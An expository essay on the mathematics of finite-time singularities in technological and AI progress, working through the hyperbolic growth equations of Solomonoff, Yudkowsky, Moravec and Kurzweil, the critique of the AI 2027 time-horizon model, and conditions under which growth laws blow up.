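# Shrinking design times and the finite-time singularity: the argument, its mathematics and its critics

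## The claim and the mathematics it needs

Technologies improve in rounds. Engineers design a chip, a factory makes it, and the engineers use it to design the next one. If each round takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, say half, then infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the quantity being improved passes every finite level before a date that one can calculate in advance. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or a blow-up. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, applied the idea to machine intelligence in 1985, and economists, philosophers and forecasters have argued since about whether anything real could behave that way, even for a while.

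The usual example concerns computing speed, and Ord (2026) gives its simplest form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Computing speed has long doubled at regular intervals. Suppose machines take over the research that produces these doublings, and the first doubling takes two years. The machine researchers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … gets arbitrarily close to 4 but never exceeds it. Ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, take 3.996 years. Twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, take about two minutes less than four years.

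In this example, the researchers' thinking speed grows without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Either could happen without the other, but they combine easily. If each generation were 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, intelligence would increase by a factor of nearly 14,000 over a hundred generations, and infinitely many generations would fit within the four years.

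The cycle time, which Ord calls the generation time, is the calendar time one round takes. It equals the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, only because each round here doubles the speed. Ord illustrates the difference with two loops, one that doubles its input every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds. Their cycle times differ, but both have a doubling time of one second. A smooth growth curve has no rounds, so it gives doubling times but doesn't determine the cycle time.

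### Four kinds of growth

The four curves below all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear: 1 + t/2 | Exponential: 2^(t/2) | Double exponential: 2^(2^(t/2) − 1) | Hyperbolic: 4/(4 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 5.15 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.86 | 7.28 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no value |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

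Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time never changes. The other two columns show superexponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential. Both have shrinking doubling times, but only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. The double exponential's doublings take 2 years, then 1.17, 0.83 and 0.64, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/n. The sum of such a series grows without limit, so the curve has a finite value at every date. A blow-up therefore requires doubling times that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

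At year 3 the double exponential is at 3.55 and the hyperbola is at 4. Anyone with noisy measurements of the first three years would struggle to tell the two apart.

### The equation behind the curves

Most of the literature works with one equation for the rate at which a quantity A grows:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant that sets the pace, and p, the feedback exponent (r in Ord's notation), measures how strongly the level of A feeds back into its growth. If A doubles, its rate of growth rises by a factor of 2^p. With p = 0, the rate stays the same and growth is linear. With p = ½, A grows as the square of time. With p = 1, the percentage growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. With p above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A.

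To solve the equation, put everything that contains A on one side, A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from a starting level A₀ at time 0. For any p other than 1 this gives

A^(1 − p) = A₀^(1 − p) − (p − 1)kt

When p is above 1, the left side is 1/A^(p − 1), which falls as A rises. The right side falls in a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero at a definite time. When 1/A^(p − 1) reaches zero, A has passed every finite level. The blow-up date is

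t∗ = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p − 1))

and on the way there A grows in proportion to 1/(t∗ − t)^(1/(p − 1)), which is what the term hyperbolic growth covers.

The quantity kA₀^(p − 1) is the initial proportional growth rate, g, so t∗ = 1/((p − 1)g). Something that now grows at 25% a year becomes infinite in 4 years if p = 2, in 40 years if p = 1.1 and in 4,000 years if p = 1.001.

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires p to be exactly 1. Ord tabulates the cases on either side. With p = 0.999, A grows roughly as the thousandth power of time and never blows up, while with p = 1.001 it grows as 1/(t∗ − t)^1000 and blows up at time t∗. No measurement of technological progress could distinguish these two exponents, but the difference has little practical importance because the blow-up is so remote when p is near 1 that both curves are effectively exponential. For the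 blow-up to occur within a human lifetime, either p must be well above 1 or growth must be very fast to begin with.

### The halving series is the case p = 2

In the example, speed is 1, 2, 4 and 8 at years 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. These points lie on the curve A = 4/(4 − t), shown in the hyperbolic column of the table. The time left before year 4 is 4, 2, 1 and ½ years, so each doubling of speed halves the time left, and speed multiplied by time left is always 4. Differentiating the curve gives dA/dt = 4/(4 − t)² = A²/4, which is the general equation with p = 2 and k = ¼.

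One of the two factors of A comes from ordinary compounding, since a doubling adds more when A is larger. The other comes from the speed of the researchers, who do A years of work in each calendar year. Without the second factor, A would grow exponentially, the familiar pattern of chip progress under human engineers.

The hyperbola differs slightly from the story. In the story, the researchers keep their old speed until the next generation of chips arrives, so their speed rises in steps, and the curve matches it only at the moments when new chips come in. Suppose instead that every small gain sped the researchers up at once, while a doubling still took two years of work by their own clock. Then k would be (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, the first doubling would take 1.44 calendar years, and the blow-up would come after 2.9 years. The exponent is 2 in both cases, but the blow-up date shifts by more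 than a year depending on when the gains take effect, which the verbal argument doesn't specify.

### When each doubling takes a fraction q of the last

Nothing depends on the fraction being exactly one half. Let the first doubling take a time T and let each later one take q times as long as the one before it. The total is T(1 + q + q² + …), a geometric series, and for q below 1 its sum is

t∗ = T/(1 − q)

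To find the matching exponent, look at the time remaining. Each doubling of A multiplies it by q. In the solution of the equation above, the time remaining is proportional to 1/A^(p − 1), so a doubling of A multiplies it by 1/2^(p − 1). Setting the two equal gives

p = 1 + log₂(1/q)

| Shrink factor q | Total time | Exponent p | Blow-up if the first doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2T | 2 | after 4 years |
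| 0.7 | 3.3T | 1.51 | after 6.7 years |
| 0.9 | 10T | 1.15 | after 20 years |
| 0.99 | 100T | 1.01 | after 200 years |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | never (exponential) |
| 2 | no limit | 0 | never (linear) |

Forecasters have applied the row for q = 0.9 to AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a model of how soon AI could do the work of the best programmers. One branch of that model extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The branch started from a horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and made each later doubling 10% shorter than the one before.

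In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) summed the series and showed that the blow-up comes after ten times the first doubling time, which here is 45 months. The approach is less abrupt than with q = ½. Ten doublings take 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours. Twenty-two doublings take just under 41 months and bring it past a million hours. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fall within the last four and a half months. After the blow-up date the formula gives meaningless results. For 2030 it gives a complex number, much as 4/(4 − t) gives −4 at year 5.

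The sum T/(1 − q) doesn't depend on the starting level of A. The curve could start at a time horizon of a nanosecond, titotal pointed out, and still reach a trillion years before the end of 2029. This is a serious objection to any forecast of this form, because the date depends only on T and q. The original model fixed q at 0.9 and made no allowance for that value being wrong. As titotal also granted, this doesn't prove that the curve is wrong, since a formula can be a decent approximation for a few years and fail later. But many different curves are superexponential, so evidence that growth is speeding up does not by itself support a constant q.

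### What "singularity" means, and whether anyone expects infinity

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well-behaved, as 4/(4 − t) does at t = 4. Writers about the future use the word more loosely. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) collects nine meanings from the literature, including accelerating change in general, an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and a shift to a new form of social organisation. Another is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of a blow-up. Only the last of the nine, infinite progress in finite time, is the mathematical sense, and Sandberg says that few people, if any, find it plausible. He allows one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about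 the final state of a collapsing universe. Chalmers likewise reserves a "very strict" sense for speed and intelligence that go to infinity, but he uses the word for an intelligence explosion of any size.

Some economists have thought that a model is refuted if it ends in an infinity. Sandberg reports that the growth theorists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen assumed infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and so ruled out every exponent above 1. They also ruled out every exponent below 1, because knowledge would then have started from zero at some date in the past. That left only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also has singularities, and they mark the places where it stops applying. Ord adds that exponential growth can't go on forever either, yet people use it to model the early part of curves that later flatten.

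This answer seems right, but if the model holds only up to some unknown point before t∗, it no longer predicts that anything will happen at t∗. The claim is then about the range, measured in doublings, over which a hyperbola describes progress better than an exponential would. Recent modellers include a stopping point from the start. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), simulate a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and they put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten in efficiency above the point where AI takes over the research.

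A quantity can also reach infinity because the way it is measured allows it. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. This would not require anything physical to become infinite.

People who accept this algebra still disagree about which curve progress follows. Solomonoff, and later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, argued that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, because machines that do their own research shorten every later round. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil holds that progress accelerates roughly as a double exponential, which has no such date. Theodore Modis holds that it levels off. He fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the turning points of cosmic and human history and placed the present about halfway up.

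## The case for a finite date

The argument for a finite date began as an argument about who designs machines, and it didn't mention dates. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected people to build the first such machine and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the first machine could design a better one than its makers could, and that one could do the same again. Chalmers takes his basic argument and the phrase "intelligence explosion" from this passage.

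Good's reasoning gives a sequence of machines, each better than the last. To get a date from it, one must also know how much better each machine is and how long it takes to design. If every design takes as long as the one before, the sequence continues forever at an even pace. If each machine improves on its predecessor by only half the previous margin, ability levels off however fast the designs come.

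In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge saw no reason why superhuman entities wouldn't create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy with evolution, in which natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

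An analogy with one past jump can't establish a rule for how later intervals shrink. A finite date requires a stronger assumption than shrinking doubling times, because a double exponential has those too and remains finite at all times.

### More researchers: Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had written down such an assumption eight years before Vinge's essay. His model starts once machines can do the work of human computer scientists. Someone then buys such machines every year, the enlarged research community makes computing cheaper, and the same money buys more machines the next year. He used four symbols:

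- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. The human community counts as 1, and c = 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
- R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- A is the rate at which a community of size 1 improves x.

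Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The equation for c simply tracks the community's growth, which equals the amount spent times what a dollar buys. The equation for ln x contains the main theoretical assumption, that the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A from the trend of his day, in which the cost of computing halved every four years. With c fixed at 1, x grows as e^(At), and a doubling in four years requires A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733.

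To combine the equations, write d(ln x)/dt = Ac as dx/dt = Acx and divide dc/dt = Rx by it. The x cancels:

dc/dx = R/(Ac), or c dc = (R/A) dx

Integrating from the starting point c = 1, x = 1 gives

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1)

and therefore Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Since Rx is dc/dt,

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the equation is approximately dc/dt = (A/2)c². This is the general growth equation with feedback exponent p = 2, as in the halving series. Any positive R leads to a blow-up, because any spending lifts c above 1, and the c² term then comes to dominate.

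The blow-up time is the integral of dc/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. When R is greater than A/2, it equals (2/(Ab)) arctan b, where b = √(2R/A − 1). When R is smaller than A/2, a logarithm replaces the arctangent. Evaluating the integral directly gives slightly shorter times than the times Solomonoff printed.

| Spending R | Solomonoff's blow-up time | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|
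| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The gap is a little over a tenth of a year each time, and he doesn't explain how he computed his figures, but his argument doesn't depend on the gap. The budget has strikingly little effect on the date. Spending a hundred times less delays the blow-up by 17 years. At very low budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long computing takes to become ten times cheaper at the ordinary four-year pace.

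Solomonoff took R = 0.1 as his realistic case. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so that 10,000 such machines, his stand-in for the whole community, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years would bring that down to about 100 million dollars. Someone who then spent ten million a year would be buying a tenth of a community annually at the starting price. The equations give this course:

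| Community size c | Years from the start | Time for computing cost to halve | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years | 11.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years | 5.7 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 1 year | 2.9 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 6 months | 1.4 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 3 months | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks | 0.1 |

Each doubling of the community roughly halves the time left, so the 2, 1, ½ series follows from the model. Later writers credit Solomonoff with the plain series, and Chalmers says Solomonoff's article was the first to set out the argument for a speed explosion. But in Solomonoff's richer model, the machines are additional researchers, and thinking speed does not appear in the equations. Chalmers partly acknowledges this in a footnote, which says that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

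The model still predicts a finite date if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that ten thousand of them make progress less than ten thousand times as fast as one. Replacing Ac with Ac^s, where s below 1 represents this crowding, and following the same steps gives dc/dt proportional to c^(1 + s) for large c. The exponent is still above 1 for any positive s, so crowding delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it. Solomonoff suspected that the model underestimates the benefit of size. In an afterthought to the article, he argued that the parts of one large machine share all their information, while human colleagues have to talk, so a machine n times as big should be far more than n times as productive.

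The more fragile assumption is that a given research effort produces the same percentage improvement however much improvement has already happened. Solomonoff knew this assumption was critical. The cost of computing had kept falling because transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits then replaced transistors. He saw enough new technologies coming to cut the cost by several more factors of ten, but beyond that he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past".

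The assumption also has a counterpart in economics. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and technology in turn determines how many people the economy can support. That model also reaches infinity in finite time. In Solomonoff's version, machine purchases replace births.

### Faster researchers: the subjective clock

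Yudkowsky removed the budget and the community from the argument and kept only speed. He announced the essay that contains this version, *Staring Into The Singularity*, in *Sites*, a short message of 18 November 1996 (Yudkowsky 1996). A blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth 2005), reproduces the essay's central passage. The passage states first that computing speed doubles every two years, then that it doubles every two years of work, and finally that it doubles every two *subjective* years of work.

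While the researchers are human, all three statements fit the record equally well, because a year of work takes one calendar year. Their predictions differ once the researchers run on the chips they design. A researcher who thinks twice as fast does two subjective years of work in one calendar year. From human equivalence on, each doubling therefore takes half as much calendar time as the one before.

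The evidence for a two-year doubling can't show whether the doubling takes two calendar years or two subjective years of work, because nobody had yet observed researchers for whom the two differ. The argument for a finite date needs subjective years, and so assumes that progress depends on thinking and on nothing else that takes calendar time, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment to finish.

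The four-year total is correct if researchers get faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If they get every improvement immediately, their speed after s subjective years is 2^(s/2), and the total is the integral of 2^(−s/2) from zero to infinity, which is 2/ln 2, or 2.89 years. Upgrade schedules between these two extremes give totals between the two figures. The total is 3.41 years with two upgrades per doubling, 3.14 with four, and 2.93 with one every subjective month. How often the researchers get new chips therefore changes the date by at most 1.1 years, provided that each upgrade is ready as soon as its design is finished.

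Chalmers makes each generation 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, but only the doubling of speed produces the four-year date, because he assumes that every generation takes two subjective years to design the next, however intelligent it is. Without the speed-up, intelligence would grow by 10% every two years, an ordinary exponential that doubles about every 14.5 years.

Speed also grows much faster than intelligence. After twenty generations, just short of the four years, the machines think roughly a million times faster than the first one and are 6.7 times as intelligent, assuming a scale on which "10% more intelligent" is meaningful.

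Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He called a fast mind of human quality "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's series if some doubling needs an idea that human-level researchers can't reach in any amount of time. It is less of a problem if chip design can keep improving through the sort of work engineers already do, as the two-year doubling assumes. Chalmers's 10% gain in intelligence per generation would help answer Vinge's objection, but Chalmers assumes that figure and offers no measurement to support it.

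### How much does knowledge buy?

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both assume that research turns into faster or cheaper computing at a constant percentage rate. The roboticist Hans Moravec took that assumption out and varied it. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works with two quantities, "world knowledge" W and computer speed V, and scales them so that no constants are needed. He begins by supposing that each additional unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

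V = exp(W)

When a constant number of people produce knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential progress in computing.

Now let computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Rearranged, this is exp(−W) dW = dt, and integrating gives −exp(−W) = t if the clock is set so that the constant vanishes. Time therefore runs through negative values up to zero, with

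W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t

V grows without bound as t approaches 0. Differentiating V gives dV/dt = V², which is Yudkowsky's argument in continuous form. Moravec's unit of time is the period in which human researchers would multiply speed by e, which is 2.89 years if speed doubles every two years. V becomes infinite exactly one unit after V = 1.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working while machines gradually overtake them. Human effort then contributes 1 and machine effort contributes V:

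dW/dt = 1 + V, so dW/(1 + exp(W)) = dt

The left side integrates to −log(1 + exp(−W)). Setting this equal to t and solving gives

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Far in the past, this is almost exactly exp(t), the human-only trend. Machines contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −log 2, which is one ordinary doubling time before the blow-up. If that doubling time is two years, the blow-up comes two years after machines and people contribute equally. This is sooner than in Yudkowsky's version because people are still contributing.

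This solution is hard to test because it stays close to exponential growth until shortly before the blow-up. Again assuming a two-year doubling time, V is only 3% above the exponential trend of its distant past when the blow-up is ten years away. It is 33% above the trend at four years and twice the trend at two. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore can't refute the equation or support it.

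Moravec then called his own starting assumption, V = exp(W), "surely too optimistic". It came from considering independent innovations, whose effects multiply. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new circuit type might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these advances would give a factor of eight. But much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may itself take more and more computation.

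So he weakened the assumption to see when the blow-up would disappear. It survived V = exp(√W) and even V = exp(W^¼). It disappeared only at V = W, where progress becomes exponential. He also tried V = W², with a story to go with it: the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, the number of computers does too, and total computing power is the product. With human work included,

dW/dt = 1 + W², which gives W = tan(t) and V = tan²(t)

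The tangent becomes infinite at t = π/2, so this much weaker assumption still produces a finite date. For large V the feedback exponent is 1.5 instead of 2, and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

Moravec found the cases between V = W and V = W² hard to analyse and joked that growth just short of a singularity must be uncomputably fast. For simple powers, the general solution of dA/dt = kA^p shows that any power of W above the first gives a finite-time singularity. Moravec returned to the boundary between growth with and without a singularity in 2003.

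This is probably the best argument for the position. A finite date requires computing power to rise somewhat faster than in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge to accumulate at a rate proportional to computing power. It doesn't require the extravagant assumption that every discovery multiplies every other. However, Moravec gives no evidence about whether real technology meets these conditions, and his reasons for doubting V = exp(W) don't show how far that assumption has to be weakened.

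In a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge considered why the Singularity might not happen and offered a mock law that would remove the finite date. It says that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If we add this law to Moravec's equations and keep even the optimistic assumption V = exp(W), where V is computer speed and W is knowledge, research proceeds at the rate log V = W, so dW/dt = W. Knowledge then grows exponentially and computer speed grows as a double exponential, so progress still accelerates but does not become infinite at a finite date.

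### Where the calendar dates came from

All of these equations count years from the arrival of machines that can do research. They don't predict when those machines will arrive, so the calendar dates depend on separate forecasts, which have been inaccurate so far.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021 from then-current computing speeds, the then-current doubling time and an estimate of the human brain's raw processing power. He assumed that human-level AI arrives when hardware matches the brain. Chalmers reads 2021 as the date of the singularity itself, but Yudkowsky's wording could also mean the year hardware matches the brain, in which case the series would end four years later.

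The year passed without either event, but Yudkowsky had given up the estimate long before. Chalmers noted in 2010 that the essay was labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends. In a much later dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky mocks forecasts of this type. A character modelled on Moravec estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, gets 10^13 operations per second, and concludes that strong AI should appear within a few years of 2010.

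Vinge also relied on the hardware trend, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was unusually explicit about what would happen if he was wrong. If the brain was far more powerful than most people assumed, or if machine minds were impossible, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement.

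Solomonoff's hardware calculations put the start of his equations in 2025 and their infinity about eleven years later, in 2036. But he thought the "most critical bottleneck" was a general theory of problem solving, not hardware. He expected the theory to take 1 to 50 years, and most of his later milestones follow from it. The transcriber of the online edition adds up the intervals and gets 2022 to 2076 for the last milestone, a machine with many times the capacity of the computer science community. In the afterthought, Solomonoff conceded that his estimate of brain hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would add 6 to 13 years at a four-year halving time. He expected his error about machine productivity to offset this.

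Chalmers agreed that software was the larger bottleneck. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades of 2010 but gave it better than even odds before 2100. His main argument is that human-level AI leads to machines slightly better than people, which lead to machines that are far better. The argument allows decades for each step, so it doesn't depend on the halving series.

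A wrong prediction of when human equivalence will arrive doesn't refute the equations, because they give only the time from human equivalence to the singularity, which is 2.89 years. But it is a reason not to treat the whole argument as a forecast, because most of the uncertainty about the singularity's date comes from the date of human equivalence, which the equations don't predict.

### What all the versions assume

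The models of Solomonoff, Yudkowsky, Moravec and Chalmers differ in what they count, but they need the same things to be true.

1. Machines can do all of the research that improves machines. If one necessary part still takes people, and people don't speed up, that part eventually sets the pace.
2. Research speeds up along with computing power, without end. No stage of a cycle can keep a fixed length in calendar time. A single month of fabrication per round, unchanged from one round to the next, would be enough to prevent a blow-up.
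3. Improvements don't become too much harder to find. Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Chalmers assume that a fixed amount of research always buys the same proportional gain. Moravec's V = W² shows that the gains can shrink a good deal and still produce a finite date, but there is a limit to how much.
4. The researchers actually get the better hardware. Only Solomonoff makes anyone pay for it. In his model old machines stay as they are and new money buys new ones, while in the other versions the whole population of researchers upgrades at no cost.
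5. No ceiling stops the process soon after it starts.

Vinge's essay depends on these too if read as predicting a finite date, though he never committed to a rule for the shrinking intervals. Good's argument needs much less, because machines that design better machines could leave human intelligence far behind even if every design took a decade.

### What the authors said about the infinity

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as one gets close, and he expected the assumption of falling computing costs to be the one that failed. He called infinity "a bit high" and instead estimated that the research community would become at least 100 times as large within the eleven years. He compared this to a century of advances, from relativity and the aeroplane to lasers and digital computers, all arriving in a single year.

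Moravec presented his equations as maximal simplifications and did not claim that computer speed would really become infinite. The tangent solution has infinitely many singularities, and he said only that he liked the one at π/2. In his 1996 message, Yudkowsky described the essay as being about how incomprehensible smarter beings would be and how futile it is to discuss life after the Singularity. Vinge used "singularity" similarly, for the point at which old models fail and people have to discard them.

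Chalmers argued that relativity and quantum mechanics, if correct, rule out an endless series, as would finite energy in a universe that obeyed only classical laws. He concluded that speed and intelligence might increase up to the limits set by physics. He thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits, which leaves room for a very large increase in a short time. Sandberg quotes a related view, from work by the physicist Didier Sornette, that a singularity in a model foreshadows a change of regime in the real system.

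On this reading, the finite date is the time by which progress reaches some limit, and it hardly matters where that limit is, as long as it is high. In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, a limit of 100 times the human research community would end the growth about six weeks before the infinity point, and a limit of 10,000 times would end it about ten hours before. But the other premises have to hold until growth reaches the limit, and the equations imply that the cost of computing is halving every three and a half hours by the time it reaches the higher one.

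## The case for acceleration without a date

Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of a technological singularity but thought a mathematical one unlikely. Moravec's equations of 1999 led to a discussion between Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge, published in 2003, in which Kurzweil argued for a curve that keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date. Ord reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with a different and much stronger argument that included the length of the design cycle in the equations.

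### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil set out his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He used the same quantities as Moravec, with W for knowledge about how to build computers and V for the computing power that a unit of money buys. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

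V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

This gives an ordinary exponential. It is the case V = W, at which Moravec's blow-up disappeared.

Kurzweil called the assumption conservative because, like Moravec, he thought that separate innovations usually multiply each other's effects. But he saw that strengthening it even modestly, to dW/dt = W², makes W infinite at a finite date.

To get acceleration without a date, he added money. The resources N that society spends on computing grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and they multiply the research effort:

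dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially, and knowledge follows a double exponential.

Sandberg objected that N grows at a steady pace in this model, whatever happens to knowledge. If better technology made the economy richer, and a richer economy spent more on computing, N would depend on W. If N were proportional to W, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would again become infinite at a finite date. Even N proportional to W^0.01 would be enough. The objection is hard for Kurzweil to answer, because he himself writes that the growing power of technology causes the economy to grow.

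Sandberg goes slightly too far in claiming that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce a finite date. A logarithmic feedback wouldn't, and Kurzweil also had an argument for a logarithm. A network with n users, he reasoned, is worth log n to each of them, so its total value is proportional to n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because a doubling of the internet makes it more valuable to him but not twice as valuable. On his view a network or a database has to grow exponentially for its value to each user to rise in equal steps. Applied to knowledge, this gives

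dW/dt = W(1 + ln W)

Substituting u = ln W turns the equation into du/dt = 1 + u, so 1 + u grows exponentially. If W = 1 at t = 0, the solution is W = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential.

The two derivations give nearly the same equation. In the model with growing resources, d(ln W)/dt is proportional to N. Since N grows exponentially, its integral over time is also proportional to N, apart from a constant. A suitable unit for W removes the constant, so ln W is proportional to N and the model becomes dW/dt = c₄W ln W. Kurzweil's steady budget growth therefore amounts to assuming that spending on computing doubles only when knowledge squares.

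His argument gives no specific reason to choose the logarithm. If the value of a network to each user grew as n^0.1, doubling the network would raise that value by 7%, which also fits his remark about the internet. Total value would then grow as n^1.1, and the corresponding growth law reaches infinity at a finite date. His other reason was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But a double exponential also quickly passes any physical limit, so the finiteness of resources can't show which curve progress follows before it reaches that limit.

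### A test for any growth law

Kurzweil's law doesn't fit the form dA/dt = kA^p for any p, since A log A grows faster than A and, once A is large enough, slower than every power of A above the first. A more general test starts from dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

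t∗ = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A blows up at t∗ if the integral converges, and otherwise grows without bound but is finite at every date. Ord calls convergence of the integral the blow-up condition. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, had used the same integral to ask which laws of self-improvement lead to a finite date.

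The three laws below each start from A = e, where log A equals 1, with a growth rate of about 100% per unit of time.

| f(A) | Time to climb from e to A | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A^1.001 | 1,000 × (e^(−0.001) − A^(−0.001)) | 999 |
| A log A | log log A | no limit |
| A (log A)² | 1 − 1/log A | 1 |

Whether a process has a date is a poor guide to how fast it is. After nine units of time, the double exponential from A log A has reached a number with about 3,500 digits, while the curve from A^1.001, which has a date, has reached a value of only about 23,000.

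In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found exact solutions on both sides of the boundary that had puzzled him in 1999. For an exponent of (n + 1)/n and a starting value of x = 1, he got the hyperbola x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. That date gets later as the exponent approaches 1.

He then tried growth laws with logarithms. From dx/dt = x(1 + log x) he got Kurzweil's double exponential, exp(e^t − 1). Squaring the logarithm, to give dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)²), produced exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.571. The two solutions behave like this:

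| Time t | exp(e^t − 1), no date | exp(tan t), infinite at 1.571 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 5.57 | 4.75 |
| 1.2 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| 1.4 | 21.2 | 330 |
| 1.5 | 32.5 | 1.3 million |

The curve that will become infinite stays below the other for the first 70% of the time to the blow-up, and it would be hard to tell from noisy data in that period which law was at work. Noise can also hide the acceleration. When Kendiukhov added random fluctuations to a hyperbolic model, high volatility made its curves look exponential.

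Kendiukhov remarks that no boundary function exists against which one could compare every other growth law to tell whether it gives a finite date. Moravec multiplied the growth rate by one more nested logarithm and got a triple exponential with no date, but raising the new factor to any power above 1 brought the date back. The same happened with each further logarithm. Kendiukhov's condition for a finite date is growth faster than some A^(1 + s), with s above zero. This is sufficient but not necessary, since A(log A)² is eventually slower than every such power and still gives a finite date.

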